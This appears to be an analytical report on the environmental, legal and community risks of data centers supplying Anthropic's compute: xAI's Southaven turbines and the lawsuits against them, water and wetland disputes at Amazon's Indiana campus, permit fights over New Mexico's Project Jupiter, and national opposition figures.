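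The nitrogen oxide result is about 25 times the 100-ton permit threshold that Reuters used. Nicholas Mailloux, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that amount would place the site among the country's 25 highest-emitting gas plants for that pollutant. He compared potential emissions at Southaven with actual emissions elsewhere, which makes Southaven look somewhat worse, but his comparison also leaves out about half of the turbines.

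The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* reports that about 46% of residents within five miles of the turbines on the Mississippi side are Black, compared with 33% countywide. On the Tennessee side, the figures are about 94% and 52%. Estimated rates of asthma exceed the county's overall rate in 27 of the 28 census tracts in that area, and estimated rates of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease exceed it in 24.

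These rates show that many people near the plant are already vulnerable, but not that the turbines made them ill. Asthma rates reflect years of exposure to many things, and the area had industrial pollution long before xAI arrived. The American Lung Association gave both Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, an F for ozone for 2022 to 2024, a period mostly before any of the turbines were running.

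There are fewer measurements of the air itself, and they conflict. *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, published by AM 920 The Answer and written by the researchers who did the analysis, compared air quality before and after Colossus 1 opened. It covered Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood 2.5 miles from the data center, and Riverview, a known pollution hot spot 6.8 miles away. The researchers modeled how the exhaust would spread and examined satellite data on fine particles, and they found little change in either place.

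By contrast, *Inside Memphis' Battle Against Elon Musk’s xAI Data Center* (Chow, 2025) reported data that linked Colossus 1 to surges in nearby pollution. Both findings could be correct, since short surges can have little effect on an average. The analysis that found minimal change also relied on technical details from the company. Any error in the number of turbines running would affect its model, and at Southaven the company publicly reported less than half as many turbines as regulators later counted. Neither study covers the much larger Southaven plant.

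Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the turbines in Southaven, installed three air monitors at her home. Scientific American reports that a preliminary analysis of four months of readings found fine particles above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. The monitors could not identify the source, and without readings from before the plant opened, they can't show how much the plant added.

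The permanent plant would pollute too. A study publicized in Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) estimated that it would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damages. The law center opposes the project, but the basic point is sound because a permit limits emissions without eliminating them.

There is therefore strong evidence that the temporary turbines can emit a lot of pollution near people with high rates of lung disease, but much weaker evidence of how much the air has worsened. The Clean Air Act lawsuit does not depend on how much it has worsened, because the permit requirement is based on what a plant could emit.

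### The lawsuits and the replies

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026. They want the federal court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum penalties for a year would total about $1.2 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's monthly fee. Penalties alone would be unlikely to change SpaceX's plans, so the request to stop the turbines matters most for Anthropic.

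The company argued that the turbines were exempt and that it had relied on the state regulator's view. Some local officials agreed. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, told Scientific American, "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal." Southaven's mayor has predicted more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in additional revenue for the city, county and schools. Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves warned in a letter to the court that an injunction could disrupt the state's economy.

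The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that limits on the turbines could harm national security because the military uses Grok. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department intervene but ruled that it could not end the lawsuit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reported that the department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has this power.

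On October 30, four days after Anthropic's public filing, Brown refused to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's air-quality plan adopts, and that the state regulator's contrary view did not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's argument that citizen lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide whether xAI broke the law. But the ruling does remove the company's main defense unless a higher court disagrees. The NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, first filed in May, still appears to be pending, and xAI has asked the federal appeals court to pause the case.

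Residents have filed a separate proposed class action over noise. An acoustics firm reported in March that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the normal background in a quiet suburb. The residents say the plant lowers their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies replied that several claims rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

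### What Anthropic risks as a tenant

The filing warns of heightened scrutiny of Anthropic's brand, but critics of the Memphis site have so far mainly blamed Musk, whose greater fame gives Anthropic some protection. Earthjustice's page on the lawsuit connects the turbines to Grok and does not mention Anthropic, and residents who spoke to reporters complained about Musk and xAI.

That protection has limits, because Anthropic's payments are public and very large. SpaceX planned to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic's fee would cover that in less than three months. Scientific American noted that the remaining cost of an unfinished water-recycling plant in Memphis was less than three days of Anthropic's payments. The short notice period also lets Anthropic leave the site within three months, so critics can fairly treat its decision to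 stay as a choice.

Anthropic could use its position as a major customer to ask for power from permitted sources or better pollution controls. Its public statements about the site have been about computing capacity instead. The Axios article *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $15 billion per year* reports that in May Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company was "expanding our partnership with SpaceX" and would add Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 through June.

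The supply risk is easier to estimate. Colossus 1 has permitted turbines, so an order against the Southaven plant would directly threaten only the roughly 105,000 GPUs that Anthropic uses at Colossus 2. At 2 kilowatts each, these need about 0.21 GW, which corresponds to about $2.9 billion of annual revenue, or 4% of Anthropic's total. Anthropic could replace some of that capacity, but probably at a high price, because it would again be buying at short notice.

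If SpaceX lost much of its power at Colossus 2, where it trains Grok, Anthropic might be affected too. SpaceX would have to choose between its own models and Anthropic's, and it could take back Colossus 1 with 90 days' notice. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for both companies, but it also warned that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business.

A sudden shutdown of every temporary turbine is probably not the most likely outcome. Judges weigh the public interest before granting an injunction, and both the state and the federal government oppose one here. The court could order pollution controls or earlier retirement of the turbines. Even an orderly transition may leave the data center with less power, because the permanent plant will have about 575 megawatts less capacity than the temporary fleet had in July. SpaceX would need grid power or other generation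 to make up the difference, unless some of the temporary turbines were spares.

An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that Anthropic has more room for error than smaller AI companies because it buys from several suppliers. He also distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that is "actually powered, permitted" and running. At Colossus 2, Anthropic has been paying for capacity whose power supply had no air permit.

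## Water use and Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic

Amazon is building a data-center campus near New Carlisle, a small town in northern Indiana, as part of Project Rainier, a group of sites it developed largely to run Anthropic's models. Many of the complaints there concern water, whereas residents near the Memphis and Southaven turbines object mainly to air pollution.

Hunt (2026) reports in The Indiana Citizen that Amazon plans 30 data centers on the campus, which will use up to 2.2 GW when all are running. If Anthropic used all of that power, it would be about 15% of the 15 GW Anthropic plans to have by 2028. In October 2025 Amazon announced that Anthropic was using Project Rainier, which was running nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but the chips are spread over several sites. The *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives neither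 the campus's current power use nor Anthropic's share of it. It also mentions 2.4 GW of demand under an agreement with the utility NIPSCO, but this appears to belong to a separate $15 billion Amazon project.

Public arguments about the campus often mix up the groundwater that builders pump out to keep foundations dry, the water that cools the finished buildings, and the water that power plants use to generate electricity for them. These uses differ enormously in volume and affect different people.

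### Pumping out groundwater during construction

The campus sits on the Kankakee Aquifer, which supplies the town's drinking water and local farmers' wells, according to ABC57's *Rising water demands amid influx of data centers*. Before building foundations in wet ground, contractors have to lower the water table by pumping out groundwater, a process called dewatering.

Amazon asked St. Joseph County for permission to pump 35 million gallons a day for 546 days to build its next set of buildings, WVPE (2026) reported in March. The water would go into the Niespodziany Ditch, which drains into the Kankakee River. At least 50 people attended the county drainage board's meeting. 95.3 MNC's *Residents voice concerns over Amazon dewatering request* (2026) describes neighbors asking whether the ditches could carry that much water. The board tabled the request indefinitely.

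Inskeep (2026) warned in *Impact and Policy Data Centers in Indiana and Surrounding States* that Amazon would pump up to 19 billion gallons during construction, a figure opponents often use. It comes from Amazon's request to pump up to 35 million gallons a day for 546 days, so it is the most Amazon asked to pump, not a measurement of what it has pumped. Still, that daily rate is about a fifth of the average rate at which people withdrew water from Indiana's Kankakee basin in 2023.

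Dewatering moves water instead of using it up. Most of the pumped water flows downstream, and some may seep back into the ground. But the water table drops most near the pumps, where a shallow household well can lose pressure or go dry. Farmers along the ditch, meanwhile, may get more water than their fields can drain.

Homeowners and farmers reported failing wells and shrinking ponds in spring 2025. WVPE's *State investigates nearby well failures as Amazon, GM build* (2025) reports that Amazon had not yet begun drawing cooling water, but it had been dewatering for months. General Motors was building a battery plant nearby. The state Department of Natural Resources examined three wells east of New Carlisle, according to InkFreeNews' *Amazon, GM Projects In St. Joseph Raise Groundwater Concerns* (2025).

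The department later blamed drought rather than the pumping. Ed Van Lue, who lives beside the campus, called that explanation "absolute nonsense" in ABC57's *Silicon Prairie*. He and his wife Yvette remember their water pressure changing around the time construction picked up. That timing suggests a link to the pumping, but a drought in the same months would have the same effect. Water levels at different distances from the site would be better evidence, because pumping lowers the water table most near the pumps, while drought lowers it across the whole area. The cause also matters financially, because Indiana law requires large groundwater users to compensate household well owners if the state finds that the users' pumping made the wells fail.

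ABC57's *Where's the Water?* reported on November 18, 2026, that neighbors were still having trouble with their wells. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective the same day.

### The wetlands

Construction has also damaged wetlands, and here the state did find fault with Amazon. Developers generally need the state to certify that filling wetlands or rerouting streams will meet its water-quality standards. The work proposed in Amazon's first application would have destroyed about 10 acres of wetlands, according to the Hoosier Environmental Council's *Wetland loss and data center clash at IDEM public hearing* (2025). More than 100 people came to the hearing that April. The council opposed the permit, objecting that Amazon planned to compensate by buying credits from a state program that was failing to replace lost wetlands.

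In August 2025 the state ordered Amazon and its contractor, Walbridge, to halt parts of the work for affecting just under an acre of wetland without authorization the summer before (Raffetto, 2025, *IDEM Halts Amazon Data Center Work Over Wetlands Violation*). Amazon withdrew its application and had to submit a new one, according to ABC57's *Citation for New Carlisle’s Amazon data center raises environmental concerns*.

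In June 2026, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management (2026) invited comments on an application from Amazon that affects two wetlands and several ditches and streams. ABC57's *Public voices concerns as Amazon seeks permit to impact wetlands* reports that the plan covers 4.88 acres of one type of wetland, 0.06 acres of another, and 3,986 feet of streams. The wetland area is about half that in the first application. Residents at the hearing still urged the state to refuse, arguing that Amazon should not receive a permit after breaking the rules.

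The halt seems to have had little effect on Anthropic. It covered only part of the site, and about two months later Amazon announced that Project Rainier was operating.

### How cooling uses water

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building must remove. The simplest method is to blow outside air past the servers. When the air is too warm, an evaporative system passes it over wet material or sends warm water through a cooling tower. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing the heat from one kilowatt-hour of computing by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters.

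Real systems need more water because evaporation leaves minerals behind, and operators have to drain and replace some of the salty water before it clogs the equipment. Klosinski's *Amazon Data Services, Inc. Wastewater Service Agreement* (2024), presented to South Bend officials in December 2024, sets out terms for handling wastewater from the New Carlisle data centers. South Bend discharges treated wastewater into the St. Joseph River, so any cooling water it receives would not return to the Kankakee basin.

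This is why anyone citing a water figure has to specify whether it measures withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes, or consumption, which S&P Global's *Beneath the Surface* defines as the part that does not return to its source.

A closed loop avoids most of this by circulating the same liquid between the chips and a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator with very large fans. Once filled, the loop needs little more water, but its fans and any refrigeration for hot days use more electricity than evaporative cooling does. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) warns that data centers without enough water for summer peaks may have to use dry cooling when the grid is already under the most strain.

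Dry cooling's extra power use can also leave less power for chips. If it added 5% to demand at a site limited to 1 gigawatt, the operator would have to reserve another 50 megawatts for the hottest hours. At Anthropic's average revenue of $13.6 billion per gigawatt, 50 megawatts of chips would account for $680 million in revenue a year. The 5% is hypothetical, but a loss on that scale would give an AI company a reason to prefer evaporating water, even where residents would rather it didn't.

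Amazon combines the two approaches. It has found that it can run buildings at 85 degrees Fahrenheit, so it cools them with outside air for most of the year and evaporates water less than 10% of the time, according to Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers*.

### Measuring water use

The industry compares sites by water usage effectiveness (WUE). Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* defines WUE as liters of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity, so a lower number is better. EPRI cites site values from 0.1 to 9.0 and a US average of 0.36.

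A data center whose chips draw 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, the worldwide average Amazon reported for 2024, it would need 1.3 billion liters, or about 350 million US gallons. At 1.8 liters, which the technical website bra-khet describes as the older industry average for open evaporative systems, it would need about 4.2 billion gallons. The higher rate is plausible because it is slightly above the 1.5 liters that evaporation alone requires.

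The table compares these rates with local water use. The Indiana Geological and Water Survey's *Data Centers Water Costs* equates 110 million gallons a year with the use of 1,000 households. Farmers in the Kankakee basin withdraw roughly 80 million gallons a day for irrigation, averaged over the year, a figure derived from the Indiana Finance Authority's *Kankakee Basin Regional Water Study* (2025).

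| Liters per kilowatt-hour | What the rate represents | Gallons a year for 1 GW | Equivalent in households | Equivalent in days of basin irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Amazon's North American average, 2025 | 185 million | 1,700 | 2 |
| 0.15 | Amazon's worldwide average, 2024 | 350 million | 3,200 | 4 |
| 0.36 | US average | 830 million | 7,600 | 10 |
| 1.8 | Older evaporative systems | 4.2 billion | 38,000 | 52 |

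Amazon's 2025 worldwide rate was 0.12. *Water stewardship* calls this seven times better than the industry average of 0.84, which Amazon calculated by multiplying an estimate of 0.56 for consumption by 1.5 to allow for drained water. Treating the US average of 0.36 the same way gives 0.54, so Amazon's rate would still be about 4.5 times better.

Quartz (2026) reports that the worldwide figures also exclude data centers where Amazon rents space, which provided about a fifth of its computing in 2024.

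### How much the campus uses

Amazon withdrew 91.7 million liters (about 24 million gallons) of water in Indiana in 2025, roughly what 220 households use in a year. On October 22, 2026, four days before Anthropic's public filing, Amazon representatives told a county water board that the New Carlisle campus uses 35 to 40 gallons a minute. Board members said this was less than they had expected, according to ABC57's *Amazon details water and energy usage at New Carlisle data center*.

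At that rate, the campus uses 50,000 to 58,000 gallons a day. Citizens Action Coalition's *AI Data Center Build Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers* says a single AI data center can use 1 million to 5 million gallons a day, roughly 20 to 100 times as much. That range may fit some other sites, but it is too high for New Carlisle at its present size.

The county limits pumping from the aquifer to 24 million gallons a day. The coalition says the limit covers Amazon and the battery plant together, while ABC57's *The Silicon Prairie* says it also applies to farmers and residents. It may not be an automatic cutoff, since a resident quoted by ABC57 understood that exceeding it would lead to talks among the users. Amazon's reported water use for all of 2025 was about equal to the limit for one day.

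The campus's water use will grow as Amazon finishes building it. At the North American rate of 0.08 liters per kilowatt-hour, a full load of 2.2 GW would need about 1.1 million gallons a day, less than 5% of the limit. With older evaporative cooling, at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, it would need 25 million gallons a day and exceed the limit by itself. Whether a campus of this size can share the aquifer therefore depends largely on its cooling system.

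Averages also understate the summer peak, which pipes and wells have to be able to supply. AWS says the St. Joseph County data centers use no cooling water from October to March and use it for only a few hours on an average day from April to September. If all 24 million gallons in 2025 went to cooling for four hours a day over those six months, the flow during those hours would have been about 550 gallons a minute, roughly 15 times the rate Amazon gave the board.

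Neither version of the fact sheet gives a water-use rate for Indiana, so outsiders can't check how efficient the campus is. One version lists a design rate of 0.01 liters per kilowatt-hour under the heading "Georgia", and a later one from AWS gives the North American average instead.

Amazon also cites two Indiana projects that it expects to conserve or improve at least 100 million gallons of water a year, four times what it withdrew in the state in 2025. One helps farmers above the Kankakee Aquifer irrigate more precisely. The other is an artificial wetland that removes nutrients from farm runoff, which benefits the river but does not increase the supply of well water.

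### Water at the power plants

Generating a data center's electricity can use more water than its cooling system, because steam power plants need water to cool their steam. *The water use of data center workloads*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory review, ranks the water needs of the local grid above the type of cooling system among the factors that determine a data center's total water use.

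According to Sierra Club's *Wait, I Use AI Every Day* (2025), coal supplies about 46% of Indiana's electricity and gas about 39%, and coal needs around six times as much water as gas. Such comparisons depend heavily on whether they count water withdrawn or water consumed. The Republic's *North-central water withdrawals in decline, Indiana Finance Authority reports* explains that the energy sector accounts for 85% of all withdrawals in north-central Indiana but returns most of that water.

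An efficient gas plant with cooling towers consumes about 200 gallons of water per megawatt-hour and a coal plant nearly 700, according to median figures the National Renewable Energy Laboratory compiled in 2012. The finished campus would use 19.3 TWh a year at full load. Generating that much electricity would consume about 11 million gallons of water a day with gas or 36 million with coal.

| Water use at New Carlisle | Gallons a day | Basis | Where the water goes |
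|---|---|---|---|
| Construction pumping | Up to 35 million | Amazon's request in 2026 | Ditches and the Kankakee River |
| Campus at its present size | 50,000 to 58,000 | Amazon's figure, October 2026 | Air and sewers |
| Finished campus | About 1.1 million | Estimate at 0.08 liters per kilowatt-hour | Air and sewers |
| Power plants for the finished campus | 11 million to 36 million | Estimate for gas or coal | Air, near the power plants |

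Probably little of the water used to generate the campus's power comes from New Carlisle. The campus's utility, Indiana Michigan Power, runs a nuclear plant on Lake Michigan and a coal plant on the Ohio River. The water those plants use can't explain a dry well in St. Joseph County.

### The dispute over scale

People who think the concern is exaggerated usually cite national totals, most commonly those from *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Latitude Media summarizes them as 17 billion gallons of direct consumption in 2023, possibly rising to nearly 33 billion by 2028, and notes that even the higher figure is about 1% of what Americans put on their lawns. The US Geological Survey estimated that farmers and other irrigators withdrew 118 billion gallons a day in 2015, so they withdrew as much in four hours as data centers consumed in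 all of 2023.

The Indiana Geological and Water Survey puts water use by US data centers at 163.7 billion gallons in 2021, almost ten times Shehabi and colleagues' figure for 2023. The Survey's figure probably includes water used at power plants.

The case for concern is stronger for individual utilities. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* looks at the capacity that water systems need on the hottest days, instead of the volume they deliver in a year. If data centers continue to use water at the 2024 rate, they could need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity through 2030, compared with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million. A utility has to build enough pumps and treatment plants for the hottest days even if they stand idle in winter, and a small town has few customers to share the cost.

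*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) accepts parts of both arguments. It notes that US utilities earn nothing on 19.5% of their water, largely because of leaks, and that this loss exceeds the total demand of data centers. But it proposes an index of the burden on each host community, because repairing a pipe in one city does not help a town elsewhere that is short of water.

The Indiana Finance Authority found that water in the Kankakee basin is generally abundant and expects it to remain so in most conditions, even if withdrawals rise from 165 million gallons a day in 2023 to 244 million in 2075. But in a future drought, its study projects autumn shortages in several parts of the basin, including one that covers part of St. Joseph County. Water supply at New Carlisle is therefore little problem in an average year, but in a dry September the county might have to choose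 whether to supply the town, the farms or the data centers.

### The filing's two water warnings

In a sentence that Heatmap News quoted, Anthropic warned that delays in securing water could slow the opening of new compute. There is little evidence of that risk at New Carlisle so far, since Amazon has plenty of water for cooling and cost is not an obstacle. At an illustrative price of $5 per 1,000 gallons, water for the finished campus would cost about $2 million a year.

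The problems at the site came from excess groundwater and officials' power over where it went. If the tabled pumping request held up one of the 30 buildings for six months, Anthropic could lose the use of about 73 megawatts and some $500 million in revenue. That risk fits the filing's warnings about permits better than its warning about water supply. Supply could be a bigger problem at a site that is in a dry region or relies on evaporative cooling.

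The evidence is much clearer for the other warning, which Raimonde quoted, about controversy over "land and water use." At New Carlisle, people were filling hearing rooms over wetlands and wells a year and a half before the filing, and residents elsewhere, including in New Mexico, have also objected over water. So far, New Carlisle residents quoted in the press have blamed Amazon, which limits the harm to Anthropic's reputation.

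The campus uses little water for cooling, but the dispute continues because neighbors are complaining about construction. Better disclosure might help with both water and construction concerns. Anthropic does not appear to publish its total water use, its water usage effectiveness (WUE) or its water use at any site. In February it promised to deploy "water-efficient cooling technologies" but set no target.

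Indiana's government has trouble providing the missing information. On December 1 it released a 102-page report on data centers that raises questions about their water use (Indianapolis Business Journal, *State report details $825M in data center tax breaks*, 2026). Two days later, state legislator Ed DeLaney said the report revealed gaps in the state's ability to assess the centers' environmental effects (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Rep. Ed DeLaney calls for hearing on Indiana data center study*, 2026). Google and Meta already report their water withdrawals for every municipality where they operate data centers. Anthropic could ask Amazon for the same figures for New Carlisle, along with the volume of groundwater its contractors have pumped.

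## Local opposition in 2026: a stalled New Mexico campus and the November votes

Residents of New Carlisle have complained for more than a year without stopping the campus there. Opponents of Project Jupiter, another AI campus in southern New Mexico, have had more effect. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle, the main tenant, had cited force majeure, a contract clause that excuses delay caused by events beyond a party's control. Oracle was worried about getting power for the site in time. Raimonde attributes the trouble to opposition from environmental nonprofits and to regulatory setbacks. The campus is meant for OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

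### An air permit, a well and a pipeline

Project Jupiter is under construction at Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County. Its developer, Stack Infrastructure, belongs to the asset manager Blue Owl. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the site will have as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

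The developers plan to power the campus from a microgrid, a small electricity network with its own generation, which a New Mexico law made possible. Critics say a last-minute amendment to the law made an "end run around public regulation" for the project, according to Guzmán (2026) in *How a law to allow microgrids made way*. The microgrid still needs an air permit and a gas supply, and opponents have contested both.

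The first permit application, in January 2026, proposed gas turbines and diesel generators. In March state officials decided to hold a public hearing, which delayed their decision by several months (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). On April 27 the New Mexico Environment Department received a new application from the developers that replaces the turbines with fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it.

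Oracle's *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026) says the new design would cut smog-forming nitrogen oxides by about 92% and particulate matter by 83%, but carbon dioxide by only 21%. The permit would still allow the project to emit more greenhouse gases in a year than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026).

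The hearing officer first scheduled the hearing for October 19, with the state's decision due by November 23. Lawyers for Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the company developing the microgrid, objected that this left the state too little time to decide. News From The States reports that the officer called the case highly technical and said he would rather look into extending the November deadline. Days later he moved the hearing up, as the developer had asked, to September 14.

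New Energy Economy, an environmental group, asked the New Mexico Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that opponents would not have enough time to study the technical evidence and prepare their case. In its petition, the group also called the hearing premature because the gas pipeline had not been cleared (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). On August 23 the court paused the permit proceeding while it considered the petition.

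The same evening, the court issued a second order, about water. The previous October, the state engineer had granted an emergency authorization for a new well to supply the construction site. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026), the engineer did so without the public notice and hearing that state law requires. The center says the well had supplied more than 103 million gallons since April. That is roughly 700,000 gallons a day, more than ten times what Amazon says its New Carlisle campus currently uses.

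According to the center's press release, the order required water use at the site to stop immediately. The order itself suspends only the authorization for water from that one well (Supreme Court of New Mexico, 2026). Willis, a local journalist, points out that it does not halt construction or the project's other water approvals. The disputed water was for construction, as in Indiana. Oracle says the finished campus will cool its chips with a closed loop and without public drinking water.

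The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, supported both petitions, arguing that state agencies had cut corners on legally required processes to accommodate the project (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico DOJ files support for Project Jupiter permit petitions*). But on September 17 the court unanimously lifted the stay on the permit proceeding (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*), and both challenges failed (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*).

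Opponents had lost both cases, but the stay was still in force on September 14, the date set for the hearing. The state now had 67 days left before its deadline to hold a hearing and decide. The pipeline also remained in dispute. Early in the year, the Texas company Energy Transfer had asked federal regulators to approve it, and in October Torrez called their review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

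In mid-October, crews were working on the data center's cooling equipment, but construction of the microgrid had not begun because the developers were still waiting for the air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). At the end of the month, neither the department nor the hearing officer would rule on the timetable, which Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called unrealistic. Oracle could end up with finished buildings and no electricity, a situation Anthropic describes in its filing.

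### What force majeure excuses

Companies usually invoke force majeure to escape an obligation, but Oracle is using it to try to postpone payments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters report that relies partly on an unnamed source. The source said Oracle can't terminate the lease under any circumstances and that the contract makes Oracle responsible for securing power.

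Oracle pays Blue Owl a lower rent during construction. The rent rises when the campus is finished, which the parties planned for 2028. If power comes late, the notice extends the low-rent period, and Blue Owl will still collect the higher rent for as many years as it originally expected, but starting later.

Based on the source's figures, a year's delay would postpone roughly $60 million of income for Blue Owl, the landlord. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, on which it earns 9% a year during development and expects to earn about 11% afterward. Oracle is in a worse position because it is responsible for the debt costs throughout and can't earn anything from chips that have no power.

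The lawyer for Yucca Growth Infrastructure, arguing for an early hearing, said her client would lose $325 million a month beginning in November, News From The States reports. She had an obvious reason to choose a high number, but even a loss one-fifth that size would exceed Blue Owl's $60 million in the first month.

It is uncertain whether the notice would survive a lawsuit. American courts generally read these clauses narrowly. New York's highest court held in *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987) that a clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event that prevented performance. Blue Owl could argue that a slow permit is an ordinary risk of building a power plant, and that Oracle accepted this risk when it took responsibility for power. Oracle could reply that it had no control over a court's stay or a federal pipeline review. Neither company has publicly taken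 the dispute that far. Blue Owl said the notice does not change the financial commitments to the project, and Oracle said the campus was still on schedule. Oracle's shares fell about 4% that day.

### How the same delay could reach Anthropic

Anthropic's exposure to a case like this is similar to OpenAI's where it rents capacity from a cloud company or SpaceX, but could be closer to Oracle's at its Anthropic Direct sites.

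| Position at Project Jupiter | Effect of late power | Where Anthropic could be in that position |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord (Blue Owl) | Higher rent starts later | Nowhere so far, since its partners own the buildings |
| Tenant responsible for power (Oracle) | Continues to pay rent and debt costs, and cannot leave | An Anthropic Direct site, if the lease gives it that duty |
| User of the chips (OpenAI) | Gets its compute late | Sites that cloud companies or SpaceX operate |
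| Developer of the power plant (Yucca) | Says it would lose $325 million a month | A site with generators that Anthropic owns |

If opponents delayed the permit at an Anthropic Direct site where the landlord has to secure the power, the landlord, rather than Anthropic, would invoke force majeure. Anthropic might owe no rent until the building was ready, but it might also have no right to compensation for the missing compute. A separate take-or-pay contract for power or chips could add to Anthropic's loss, because a delay excused under one contract is not necessarily excused under another.

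Much depends on contract terms that aren't public. An investor would benefit most from knowing which party must obtain the permits at each large site, and whether Anthropic's payments start on a fixed date or only when power arrives.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

At least 106 US data-center projects worth about $198 billion were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in Raimonde's article on the filing. Data Center Watch is an initiative of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. Miquel Vila, an analyst of supply chains and political risk, maintains it, according to Fortune (2026).

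Data Center Watch publishes summaries of its reports and sells the full versions. Only the paid edition of *Q1 2026* (2026) includes project-level data, so most readers can't check which projects are on the list or why. The table combines the group's published figures with figures from Fortune and from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups |
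|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Not given | $64 billion | 142 |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The counts for the two quarters of 2026 add up to 120 projects, but Raimonde gives 106 for the half-year. Some projects probably faced trouble in both quarters, and the half-year count may include them only once. The $198 billion total, however, is the exact sum of the two quarterly values, so it may count those projects twice.

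The $198 billion figure also combines blocked and delayed projects. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the same proportions held in 2026, about $56 billion of the $198 billion would be blocked and the rest delayed. Delays can also be short. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

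Delays also have causes other than opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 would be late or might never be built. Sightline blamed limits on power and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition. Data Center Watch's total can therefore include a project that faces local opposition but is actually held up by the lack of a transformer.

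Still, these flaws are too small to explain the trend. Cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025 and exceeded 20 in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune. The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the same quarter, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Only ten more groups had formed by the end of the second quarter, but TechSpot reports that the affected projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates halted investment at $64 billion for the third quarter.

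### What the polls measure

Polls in 2026 found large majorities against data centers. Gallup reported in May that 70% of Americans opposed them, and a Heatmap poll put the figure at 75%. In September the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 65% of voters opposed local AI data centers and 11% supported them.

The two answers in the September poll add up to only 76%, which leaves about a quarter of voters neutral or undecided. Among those who took a side, 86% were opposed. When a poll offers no middle option, some undecided people pick a side, so September's lower figure of 65%, compared with 75%, is weak evidence that opinion changed over the summer.

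Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, writes that more than 70% of Americans oppose data center construction "in their area". Many of them might accept a data center in another state, as they might an airport or a prison. But local opinion is the relevant measure for Anthropic, because every data center is in somebody's area and county officials answer to the people who live there.

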